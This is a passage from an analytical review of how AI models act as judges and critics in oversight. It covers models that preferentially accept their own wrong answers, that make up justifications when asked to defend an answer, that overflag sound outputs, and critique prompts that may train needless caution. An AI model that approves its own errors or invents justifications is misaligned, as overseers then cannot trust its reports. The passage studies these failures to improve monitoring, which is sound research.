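2. It turns the disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about the image, such as which side a finding is on.
3. It looks at the image and answers this question without seeing either earlier answer.
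4. It receives that observation and the two earlier answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if it picks the original.

Averaged across the six models, MirageCheck reduced false acceptance from 71 to 45 per cent, but it also reduced acceptance of correct answers from about 81 to 64 per cent. The improvement is not explained by stricter standards alone. On one dataset, MirageCheck raised the average of the true positive and true negative rates from 56 to 64 per cent, whereas that average fell when Jin and colleagues cancelled the same number of acceptances at random. MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, so running it on every answer would be expensive.

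Two variations help show what the procedure corrects. Letting the model see both answers while it examined the image raised false acceptance by 3.0 points. Revealing in the last step which answer was the original raised it by only 1.1 points, which could have been chance. Knowing which answer was the original therefore seems to matter less than seeing the answers while examining the image, although the second variation did not place the original answer in the model's own turn.

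False acceptances can do more damage when the verdict guides the next attempt. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop in which each model answered, verified its answer and received the verdict and explanation before trying again. With ordinary verification, average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 per cent, and at least two thirds of the initially wrong answers in every dataset ended up wrong and accepted. For the next attempt, models were prompted for "a corrected answer". This wording implies an error and may have led them to abandon some correct answers.

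With MirageCheck, accuracy ended at 41.3 per cent, almost exactly where it began. The share of initially wrong cases in which the model approved a wrong answer at least once fell from 87.7 to 42.7 per cent. Better verification kept the loop from doing harm but did not improve accuracy. On three of the five datasets, however, false acceptances became more common for MedGemma, which had shown the strongest preference for its own errors.

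### Crossing polarity with authorship

To isolate acquiescence, an experiment would have to vary both the polarity of the question and who wrote the answer. None of the studies reviewed here does both. Hwang and colleagues reversed the question but did not have models judge their own outputs. Jin and colleagues varied who wrote the answer but used only one wording of the question.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked models both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. They supplied the answers themselves, and used the two questions to reduce bias rather than to measure it. Their other results suggest that supplied errors are a poor substitute for a model's own. GPT-5.4 gave the right score for only half of a set of basketball games from around 2013, but when the researchers proposed scores, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and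 rejected 88 per cent of the altered ones. A model is less likely to believe an error that someone else introduced than one it made itself, so testing it on supplied errors can make it look better at checking its own answers than it is.

More reasoning did not reliably remove the tendency to approve. As reasoning effort increased, GPT-5.4 became more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, while Gemini 3 became less likely to accept either.

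A crossed experiment would give each judge its own wrong answers and those of other models, and ask about each answer in both wordings. The invented figures below show the percentage of wrong answers a judge might accept.

| Author of the wrong answer | "Is this answer correct?" | "Is this answer incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 90 | 60 |
| Another model | 70 | 40 |

Reversing the question lowers acceptance by 30 points in both rows, which corresponds to a 15-point lean towards yes in each wording. Under either wording, the judge accepts 20 points more of its own errors than of other errors, so the lean towards yes does not explain that preference. Placing each answer in both the user's turn and the judge's turn would help to separate repeating an error from favouring its own text. Balanced answer labels, as in Huang's experiments, would show how much of the lean was verdict attachment.

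Reversing the riddle question would be useful even without other models' answers. If Gemini 2.5 Pro still said yes 97 per cent of the time when asked whether its answers were incorrect, it would be contradicting itself on nearly every riddle. If it said yes only 3 per cent of the time, it would be consistently judging its wrong answers to be right.

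## How the wording of a request for criticism affects AI critics in oversight

Asking for criticism instead of a verdict is an obvious remedy when a model tends to approve wrong answers, but the wording of the request can also suggest an answer. "Find the errors in this answer" implies that there are errors, while "Explain why this answer is correct" is a request for approval and implies that there are none. "Decide whether this answer contains errors" is neutral.

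A critic's *catch rate* is the share of flawed outputs that it flags, or a judge's true negative rate. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that it flags, or one minus the true positive rate. Suppose a model correctly answers that 17 × 24 is 408. A critic asked to find the errors has no natural way to reply that there are none, so it may complain that the working is missing. If the model instead answers 398 and the critic is asked to explain why that is correct, it may make up a justification. We therefore expect a request that assumes a flaw to raise both rates, and a request for approval to lower both.

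### Thresholds and discrimination

Suppose a critic forms a level of suspicion about each output and flags those above a threshold. Wording that lowers the threshold makes the critic flag more outputs, both flawed and sound. *Discrimination* is how well the critic's suspicion separates flawed outputs from sound ones. A critic with better discrimination can catch more flaws without raising more false alarms.

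Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, measures discrimination as

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A critic that flags flawed and sound outputs equally often has a *d′* of 0.

A critic that catches 60 per cent of flawed outputs and flags 5 per cent of sound ones has a *d′* of 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. A critic that catches 80 per cent and flags 20 per cent of sound outputs has a *d′* of 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7. The second critic catches more flaws only because it flags more readily. If the first lowered its threshold until it also flagged 20 per cent of sound outputs, it should catch about 85 per cent of the flawed ones. These figures are approximate, because the formula assumes that suspicion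 follows bell curves of equal width for flawed and sound outputs.

Wording can also improve discrimination, for example by getting a critic to redo a calculation it would otherwise have skimmed. Detecting this improvement requires both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

### "Detect errors" and "evaluate the response"

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) directly compares wordings of a request for criticism. It introduces ReaLMistake, a set of 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B that experts had checked for mistakes. The two models had written maths problems to a specification, compared claims with evidence, or decided whether a factual question could be answered. Twelve models, from Gemma 7B to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then acted as critics.

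One prompt asked the critic to detect errors in the response, and another asked it to evaluate whether the response was valid. Both used the same definition of an error and let the critic answer that there was none, so "detect errors" suggested a flaw but didn't require the critic to find one. That wording nevertheless raised recall, the share of actual errors the critic caught, by an average of 16.9 per cent. Listing "error" before "no error" in the answer options also raised recall, by 16.0 per cent when the prompt asked for errors and 27.2 per cent when it asked about validity.

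The effect of wording varied a lot across models and tasks. Its standard deviation was 20.3 per cent, larger than the average effect, and the catch rates of the strongest models hardly changed with the wording.

Kamoi and colleagues found that wording had no consistent effect on *precision*, the share of flags that are right. However, "detect errors" may have produced more false alarms as well as catching more mistakes. Precision is a weak test of this because between 62 and 81 per cent of the responses in each group contained errors, so even random flags would usually have been right. If 62 per cent of responses are flawed and a new wording raises the catch rate from 40 to 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 20 to 40 per cent, precision falls only from 77 to 71 per cent, a change that variation between models could easily hide.

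The published precision and recall also give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, averaged over the prompts. When the critics checked GPT-4's decisions about which questions were answerable, Llama 2 70B flagged about 79 per cent of the flawed responses and 69 per cent of the sound ones. The newer of the two GPT-4 versions flagged about 13 per cent of the flawed responses and 3 per cent of the sound ones. It missed far more of the flawed responses than Llama 2 did, but it was better at telling them from sound ones, with a *d′* of about 0.8 against Llama 2's 0.3.

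A majority vote over five samples from one model, or over several models, did not improve detection, perhaps because most votes shared a misplaced threshold.

### Prompts that give away the verdict

Stronger hints can get a model to argue for a chosen side. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used this to collect two arguments about each of 648 short programs, about half of which contained a bug. One argument said the program worked and the other said it didn't. The researchers first asked an early version of GPT-4 whether each program worked, which gave them one side, and then used a leading prompt to get the other.

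When GPT-4 had wrongly faulted a correct program, the researchers asked it to explain how the code "correctly solves the problem", and it reliably wrote a defence. When it had approved a program, they asked it to "point out the bug". This did not always work, so for the remaining programs they asked for a deliberately misleading argument. Because they were building a dataset rather than measuring the effect of wording, they did not report how often each prompt succeeded.

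One program was supposed to print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains, but it skipped any height equal to the one before. GPT-4 described the check for equal heights as unnecessary but harmless when arguing for the program, and as the bug when arguing against it. The second argument is right, because the program prints only two heights if two of the top three mountains are equally tall.

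Here the leading prompt produced the correct verdict, but the argument for a correct verdict can still be flawed. Programmers who reviewed the arguments found problems in 323 of the 648 with correct conclusions.

### The dispute over self-correction prompts

In self-correction, a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. A false alarm does visible damage when it leads the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

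Jie Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that asking a model to correct its own answers usually made them worse when it had no outside feedback. They told the model to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then to improve the answer based on those problems. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from about 76 to 38 per cent after one round.

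Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, objected that this wording pushes the model to change its answer. In their example, a model asked where you can find a snake in tall grass correctly chose "field". When asked to find problems, it wrote that snakes also live in other places and switched to "tropical forest". When Liu and colleagues instead asked it to "verify whether the response above provides the most appropriate answer" and then answer the original question again, it kept "field".

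They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Jie Huang and colleagues had used a higher setting. If a model gives probability *α* to the verdict that its answer is correct at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* the probability is

*p* = *α*^(1/*T*) / (*α*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *α*)^(1/*T*))

With *α* = 0.7, the model rejects the answer in 30 per cent of runs at a temperature of 1, in about 16 per cent at 0.5 and in almost none near zero. Random verdicts could therefore cause some of the damage that seems to come from wording. Liu and colleagues found that higher temperatures harmed self-correction in GPT-3.5 but affected GPT-4 less.

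At zero temperature, self-correction barely changed GPT-3.5's accuracy on the everyday questions. Accuracy rose from 75.92 to 76.00 per cent when the model gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49 per cent when the reasons came first. When the original answer came without reasoning, a verdict-first check lowered accuracy from 75.35 to 74.77 per cent. These results suggest that Liu and colleagues had mostly prevented damage, which a critic could also do by approving every answer, rather than made the model good at finding its mistakes. The instruction "Verify whether the response provides the most appropriate answer" names the favourable verdict, so it may encourage approval for the same reason that "find problems" encourages complaints.

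Loaded wording is also unlikely to explain every failure. When Jie Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 that the answer could be correct or incorrect, both models still lost accuracy.

### Repairs and damage

Newer models can still make their answers worse overall when told to find problems in them. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave Jie Huang's prompt to five models that do not reason at length before answering, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The models reviewed their own answers to 1,025 textbook questions about materials science. Their revisions made 342 answers worse and 233 better, and accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points.

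In 69.6 per cent of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something correct. That is about 238 answers, so these false criticisms alone made more answers wrong than self-correction fixed. The next most common cause, at 8.7 per cent, was unnecessary changes to rounding or precision. The review also missed many real mistakes. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, 56.1 per cent did not change.

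Since Zhang and colleagues did not test a neutral prompt, they could not tell how much of this damage the wording caused. The damage also depends on how many answers are right to begin with, because only right answers can be spoiled. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *a* × *d*

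In *MatSciBench*, initial accuracy (*a*) was about 67 per cent, which implies that the models repaired about 14 per cent of their wrong answers (*r*) and spoiled about 10 per cent of their right ones (*d*). At those rates, self-correction would help only if fewer than *r*/(*r* + *d*), or about 58 per cent, of the initial answers were right. The rates vary with the question, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 points on hard ones.

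A neutral critic appeared to do better in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). The prompt told the critic not to assume that the answer was either correct or wrong. The critic could report an error only if it could point to a specific mistake in fact or logic, and it could reply "No errors found." Accuracy rose for all five models on about 500 short-answer questions from a difficult reasoning test. The middle two columns of figures below are calculated from the published results.

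| Model | Initial accuracy (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17.0 | 24 | 15 | +8.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8 | 24 | 14 | +3.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3 | 7 | 22 | +11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2 | 25 | 24 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9 | 0.5 | 9 | +1.4 |

Three of the models changed about a quarter of their right answers to wrong ones, a much larger share than the models in *MatSciBench* did when told to find problems. Their accuracy still rose because most of their initial answers were wrong. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had started at 67 per cent accuracy and changed right answers to wrong and wrong answers to right at the same rates, its accuracy would have fallen by about 11 percentage points.

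This makes the gains here and the losses in *MatSciBench* poor evidence that neutral wording works better, though it does not show that neutral wording causes more damage, because the models and questions differed. Stav and colleagues did not compare wordings either, and their revision prompt asked for "a new, correct solution", which could encourage changes even after a favourable critique. Some of the gain may also come from having the model work on the question a second time.

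How easy an answer is to check seems to matter a great deal. Stav and colleagues also gave the models logic puzzles in which they had to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula held. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, clause by clause. Four of the five models changed fewer than 1 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones, and every model corrected about half or more of its wrong answers. The prompt described the critic as strict and sceptical for both the puzzles and the reasoning test, so that description does not explain why the models abandoned right answers at different rates on the two tasks.

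### Critics that train models

A request that assumes a flaw does less harm when most outputs are flawed. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used such requests to train a model to be less harmful. A typical one began "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful". The model wrote a critique and revised its response, and the researchers later trained it on the revisions.

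The assumption of harm was often correct, because the responses came from a model trained only to be helpful, answering prompts written to draw out harmful replies. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary rewrite, which may matter little. The same request would produce mostly false alarms in ordinary conversations, where few responses are harmful, and the model could learn to be needlessly cautious.

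In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. They then trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques that people rated highly. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.

They could adjust this trade-off without rewording the request. The system generated many critiques of the same code and chose the one with the highest value of

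score = predicted human rating + *λ* × number of passages criticised

A larger *λ* favours longer lists of complaints, which contain more of the real bugs and more invented ones. Raising *λ* works like lowering the threshold for reporting a bug, but a developer can control the effect much more precisely with *λ* than by choosing between the prompts "find the errors" and "check for errors".

### Critics that help people

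An overseer who reads a critique can dismiss a bad complaint. In McAleese and colleagues' tests, people working with CriticGPT wrote critiques with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone, and found more bugs than people without it. An earlier paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), found that model critiques helped people notice about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries.

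This depends on the critique identifying the real problem. Besides the programs, *FindTheFlaws* contains long solutions to questions in medicine, science and mathematics, with experts' notes on the errors in each flawed one. Recchia and colleagues asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 whether each solution was correct or flawed, and to describe any errors. The prompt was neutral about the verdict but told the critics to look for subtle mistakes.

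The table compares three of the critics on answers to medical exam questions and on solutions to graduate-level science questions. The fifth column shows the share of flawed solutions for which the critic described the error the experts had recorded. The values of *d′* are calculated from the two rates.

| Critic | Questions | Flawed solutions flagged (%) | Sound solutions flagged (%) | Right error described (%) | *d′* |
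|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Medicine | 56 | 6 | 36 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Science | 96 | 62 | 53 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Medicine | 79 | 5 | 54 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Science | 92 | 42 | 65 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | Medicine | 48 | 2 | 30 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | Science | 75 | 34 | 41 | 1.1 |

With almost the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 6 per cent of the sound medical answers and 62 per cent of the sound science solutions. It was only slightly worse at telling sound from flawed answers on science, so most of the difference came from a lower threshold for flagging. A developer who tested a neutral prompt on the medical questions alone would not have expected so many false alarms on the science questions. The medical set contains only 62 sound answers, though, so its false-alarm rates are imprecise.

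Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 96 per cent of the flawed science solutions but described the recorded error in only 53 per cent. An overseer reading a critique that flagged a solution without describing the recorded error could have rejected the solution for the wrong reason, or checked the complaint, found it baseless and accepted the flawed solution. Some of these mismatches may be disagreements about which mistake comes first. Even a model that saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side identified the recorded first error in only 74 per cent of the science cases.

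### A fresh critic and a critic with a history

A critic that reviews several drafts also has its own earlier comments in the conversation. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a mathematical proof and another criticises it. The critic normally has access to its earlier reviews but starts afresh every three rounds. If a critic with a history accepts a proof, a fresh critic must also accept it before the system can return it as a solution.

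The system attempted ten research problems in a competition judged by mathematicians, who considered six of its solutions correct or in need of only minor revisions. On another problem, the critic with a history accepted the draft in seven rounds, and a fresh critic rejected it each time. The mathematicians agreed with the fresh critics that the proof was incomplete.

The history may have made the critic more lenient, much as models in Khullar and colleagues' tests were more lenient about text in their own turn. But the two critics also received different requests. The fresh critic had to act as a strict referee and look for any issue that could affect the proof's validity. In a follow-up request, the critic with a history had to say which of its earlier concerns the author had addressed, which remained and whether there were new ones. It also had to reread the whole proof, but a critic focused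 on its earlier list could still accept a draft because the author had dealt with every item. The critic with a history also saw the author's notes on the revision, which the fresh critic in the final check did not. Schmitt and colleagues' results therefore support a fresh review but don't show which of these differences made it stricter.

Strictness was a drawback on another problem, where the critic rejected every version of a proof that the mathematicians accepted with minor revisions. On a third, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its references did not support. When Schmitt and colleagues later gave that proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It correctly assessed how serious the gap was after it was given a human solution. Like GPT-4 with the mountain program, it had found something relevant but misjudged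 its importance. A request to search harder might not fix that mistake.

### When to accept more false alarms

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are flawed, and can use either of the two critics from the start of this section. The cautious critic catches 60 per cent of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. The eager critic catches 80 per cent of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the sound ones.

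| Critic | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | False alarms | Total flags | Flags that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | 20 | 47.5 | 77.5 | 39 |
| Eager | 40 | 10 | 190 | 230 | 17 |

The eager critic catches more flaws, but its flags are right less than half as often because there are 19 sound outputs for every flawed one. Finding 10 more flaws means checking 152.5 more flags, or about 15 for each extra flaw.

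If a missed flaw costs *L* and checking a flag costs *c*, the eager critic is the better choice when

10 × *L* > 152.5 × *c*

In other words, missing a flaw must be more than about 15 times as bad as having to check a flag. That is plausible for a security hole in software that a bank is about to release, but much less so for an awkward sentence in a summary. If nobody checks the flags and the system simply discards flagged outputs, *c* applies only to the sound outputs it discards. With the eager critic, the system then discards about 14 more sound outputs for each extra flaw it stops, which may be acceptable if outputs are easy to replace.

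The calculation assumes that the overseer recognises every real flaw the critic flags, but someone who has just dismissed five false alarms may not look closely at the sixth flag. If the cautious critic's overseer does recognise every real flaw flagged, the eager critic leads to more confirmed flaws only if its overseer recognises more than three quarters of the real flaws it flags. The cautious critic is also better for an overseer who has a fixed amount of time and can't tell which flags are most serious. In the time needed to check 77 flags, the overseer would find about 30 flaws with the cautious critic but only about 13 with the eager one.

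The balance changes when flaws are common. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were flawed, 92 per cent of the cautious critic's flags and 80 per cent of the eager critic's would be right, and each extra flaw the eager critic caught would take fewer than two additional checks. Many tests of critics, including the science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, use equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs. An overseer who reviews mostly sound outputs should therefore recalculate the precision for the share of flaws they expect, using the catch and false-alarm rates from such a test if its outputs are similar enough.

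## Balanced keying and reversed items applied to models

Rewording a question or request can change which way a judge leans, but it's hard to predict by how much. Balanced keying is meant to cancel out any lean rather than prevent it. Psychologists have long used the method in questionnaires, but they still disagree about whether it does more good than harm.

### Estimating quality and bias

Let *O* be a respondent's average rating on ordinary items and *R* its average on reversed items. With enough items for the noise to average out, the response model of Meyer and colleagues gives

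*O* = *θ* + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

Subtracting the lines removes the bias *b*, and adding them removes the trait *θ*:

*θ* = *m* + (*O* − *R*) / 2

*b* = (*O* + *R*) / 2 − *m*

Suppose a judge rates its agreement with statements about an answer on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3. Its average rating is 4.5 for "The answer is accurate" and 2.5 for "The answer contains errors". The estimated quality is 3 + (4.5 − 2.5)/2 = 4.0, and the estimated bias is (4.5 + 2.5)/2 − 3 = +0.5. A developer who used only the first statement would record a quality of 4.5.

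An uneven mix of items leaves part of the bias in the score. If a share *p* of the items are reversed, and the developer flips their ratings before averaging, then

*score* = *θ* + *b*(1 − 2*p*)

With one reversed item in four, half the bias remains and the answer scores 4.25.

The formulas also assume that the bias never pushes a response past the end of the scale. A judge with the highest opinion of an answer (*θ* = 5) and a bias of +1 cannot respond with 6, so it gives 5 to the ordinary statement and 2 to the reversed one. The formulas then estimate a quality of 4.5 and a bias of +0.5, both too low. Balanced items are therefore least accurate for the best and worst outputs.

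### Personality tests for 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied these formulas to a 300-item personality questionnaire, using answers from 56 models and existing answers from 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were commercial, including GPT-5.4 and Claude models. Each model rated each item in a fresh conversation. For neuroticism, an ordinary item was "I worry about things" and a reversed one was "I keep my cool".

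For each trait, the researchers correlated the respondents' averages on ordinary items with their averages on reversed items. The last column leaves out five models that answered every item with the same number.

| Trait | People | All models | Without five constant models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
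| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

People who agreed more with the ordinary items agreed less with the reversed ones, as they should, but models that agreed more with one set also agreed more with the other.

The sign of the correlation shows whether respondents differ more in trait or in bias. Differences in trait push *O* and *R* apart, and differences in bias move them together, so their covariance is

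Cov(*O*, *R*) = Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*)

This is positive when bias varies more than the trait. It holds even if trait and bias are related, because the terms for their relationship cancel. If they are unrelated, *O* and *R* each have a variance of Var(*θ*) + Var(*b*), and the correlation is

*ρ* = (Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*)) / (Var(*b*) + Var(*θ*))

Rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

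*bias share* = (1 + *ρ*) / 2

For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9 per cent of the variation between people and (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84 per cent of the variation between models. Across the five traits, the share is 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models.

Misreading negations does not explain the result. When Meyer and colleagues kept only the reversed items without a negation, correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08. Model size does not explain it either, since larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones and the difference was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten commercial models showed weaker positive correlations than the open ones, but ten is too few for a reliable estimate.

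### Large shares and large biases

A share of 84 per cent could mean that the bias is large or that the models hardly differ in the trait. Suppose the bias has a standard deviation of 0.2 points in both people and models, while the trait has a standard deviation of 0.6 points in people and 0.1 in models. Bias then accounts for 0.04/(0.36 + 0.04) = 10 per cent of the variation between people and 0.04/(0.01 + 0.04) = 80 per cent of the variation between models, although the models are no more biased than the people.

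Something like this seems to have contributed to the contrast between the models' trait estimates, which clustered near the midpoint of the scale, and the people's, which were spread out. A model that gives the same number to every item has equal values of *O* and *R*, so the formula puts it exactly at the midpoint even though its answers contain no information about the trait. A midpoint estimate therefore need not mean that a model has a moderate character.

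The size of the bias is better evidence than the share. Ignoring direction, the median bias of the commercial models was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The open models were generally more biased. Meyer and colleagues argue that random noise inflates the estimates for individual people, and found that both groups of models were more biased than the average across people. But that average understates how biased individuals are, because averaging thousands of people cancels opposite biases as well as noise. The case for an unusually large bias is therefore fairly strong for open models and weaker for the best commercial ones.

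Models can also differ in the content of their judgements when the task allows it. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on properties such as how exciting or how masculine they were. On average, 16.9 per cent of the variation in ratings came from how individual models rated particular words, after removing what the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and noise. This share ranged from 4.8 per cent for how positive a word was to 34.0 per cent for its association with men or women. The general tendency cannot be treated as purely a response bias, because a model might really judge most words to be exciting, and the prompts for most properties ran in only one direction.

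The 81 to 90 per cent figure also describes differences between models, whereas a developer with one judge mostly cares about differences between outputs. A judge that adds half a point to every output's rating still ranks the outputs correctly, because its bias doesn't change the differences between them. The developer can run the correlation test on this judge by treating each output as a respondent. A strongly negative correlation between the ratings for "accurate" and "contains errors" would mean that perceived quality varies much more across outputs than the judge's bias does.

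### Reliability from one-sided items

A response bias can by itself make a questionnaire's items correlate with one another, which researchers commonly treat as a sign of reliability. Two ordinary items both contain *θ* + *b*, so their covariance is Var(*θ*) + Var(*b*). A reversed item contains *θ* − *b* after flipping, so its covariance with an ordinary item is only Var(*θ*) − Var(*b*).

Suppose the trait has a variance of 1 among the respondents, the bias 4 and the noise on each item 5. Any two ordinary items then correlate at (1 + 4)/10 = 0.5, while an ordinary and a flipped reversed item correlate at (1 − 4)/10 = −0.3. The usual summary is Cronbach's alpha, which for *n* items with an average correlation *r* is

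*α* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten ordinary items give an alpha of 0.91, which most researchers would call excellent. When the same respondents answer five ordinary and five reversed items, the average correlation between items falls to about 0.06 and alpha to 0.37. Alpha was high in the first case mostly because of the respondents' bias.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 measures (the five personality traits and 24 questionnaires and choice tasks about risk-taking). On measures with few or no reversed items, the average inter-item correlation in the models' answers was 0.61, and alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced measures, the average correlation was about zero and alpha was sometimes negative. Across the measures, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the average inter-item correlation was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. The models' pattern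 persisted when the researchers changed the order of the answer options, showed the models earlier items, or took the answers from token probabilities.

Reliability figures for judges can also mislead because they depend on how much the answers differ in quality, as Zhu (2026) describes in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. An alpha-like coefficient was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7 per cent, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. The coefficient also did not show that nearly all the judge's errors were too lenient. The judge accepted 10.4 per cent of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that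 were present.

### Objections to reversed items

Weijters and Baumgartner (2012), in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, recommend that researchers keep using reversed items, but with caution. The items help control acquiescence and cover more of a concept, but often lower reliability. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, would rather drop reversed items, arguing that the confusion these items cause outweighs the benefit.

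Reversed items often confuse people. Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008), in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed Likert items*, found that people answered on the same side of the scale for an item and its reversal about 20 per cent of the time. Steinmann (2024), in *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items*, reports rates from 1 to 36 per cent across studies. Among pupils in their fourth year of school, aged about ten, 2 per cent answered inconsistently in Sweden and 36 per cent in Honduras.

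Reversed items expose bad data from careless respondents, which researchers can then remove, but they create bad data when people can't follow the wording. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2018), in *Misresponse to survey questions*, tracked readers' eye movements and concluded that this difficulty may matter more than researchers had assumed. Steinmann therefore recommends using only positively worded items for weak readers.

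**Misread negation** clearly affects models, since the smaller judges in Hwang and colleagues' experiments often contradicted themselves when a question was negated. But an item can be reversed without being negated, or negated without being reversed. Baumgartner's slides, also titled *Misresponse to Survey Questions*, illustrate this with "talkative", "not talkative", "quiet" and "not quiet". The same design would distinguish a judge that overlooks "not" from one that always agrees. The table shows how each would respond to the correct answer to 17 × 24.

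| Statement about the answer 408 | Accurate judge | Judge that overlooks "not" | Judge that always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is correct" | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| "It is not correct" | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| "It is wrong" | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| "It is not wrong" | Agree | Disagree | Agree |

With only the first two statements, the last two judges look identical. Adding "It is wrong" tells them apart.

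Careless reading is less of a problem for models if each item has its own conversation. In *Reversed Item Bias*, Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert (2013) asked 306 British adults about their self-esteem. A general tendency to agree could not explain some of the inconsistency in their answers. The variance from this unexplained inconsistency was nearly four times as large when reversed items came right before or after a block of ordinary ones as when other questions separated them. People probably came to expect more items of the same kind and stopped reading closely. A model given one item at a time cannot form that expectation, but a judge given a whole rubric in one prompt might.

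Item order also affected people's answers. Those who saw a reversed item first reported self-esteem 0.29 points lower on a seven-point scale. Weijters and colleagues attribute this to people recalling evidence that fits the first statement they read. If a judge looked for evidence supporting each statement separately, it would rate both "accurate" and "contains errors" too highly. This would appear as a positive bias in the formula, and balanced keying would cancel it if the effect were equally strong for both statements.

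**Imperfect opposites** are as much of a problem for models as for people, because the fault lies in the items. The judge that gave 4.5 for "The answer is accurate" and 2.5 for "The answer contains errors" may have been unbiased, since an answer can be accurate overall but contain a small slip. In Baumgartner's extraversion example, switching from "talkative" to "quiet" clearly weakened the items' connection with extraversion, while the effect of adding "not" was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Steinmann advises anyone who still mixes ordinary and reversed items to use antonyms that are unambiguous opposites. "Correct" and "wrong" meet that standard for exact answers. For other outputs, a developer may have to choose between a negation that the judge may misread and an antonym that may mean something slightly different.

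Critics also say that reversed items create **separate method factors**. Reversed items often correlate more with one another than with ordinary ones, so a statistical analysis finds two traits where the researcher meant to measure one. *More than just noise* describes simulations in which this happened when only 10 per cent of respondents answered the reversed items carelessly. Researchers may then mistake the wording effect for a real distinction, such as one between positive and negative self-esteem. A developer who analysed a judge's ratings of many outputs could make the same mistake. A constant bias matters less to a developer who averages the ratings, but the average would still mix two different qualities if the items really measured two.

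Lower reliability is a weak argument against using reversed items with models. In people, reversed items may lower reliability by causing confusion as well as by removing bias, but in the models Meyer and colleagues studied, most of the apparent reliability came from the bias. There is some evidence that models find reversed items harder, though. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), models tried to reproduce people's answers to 68 questions about work and organisational change, and did slightly worse on the reversed ones.

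### Balance in a judge's scores

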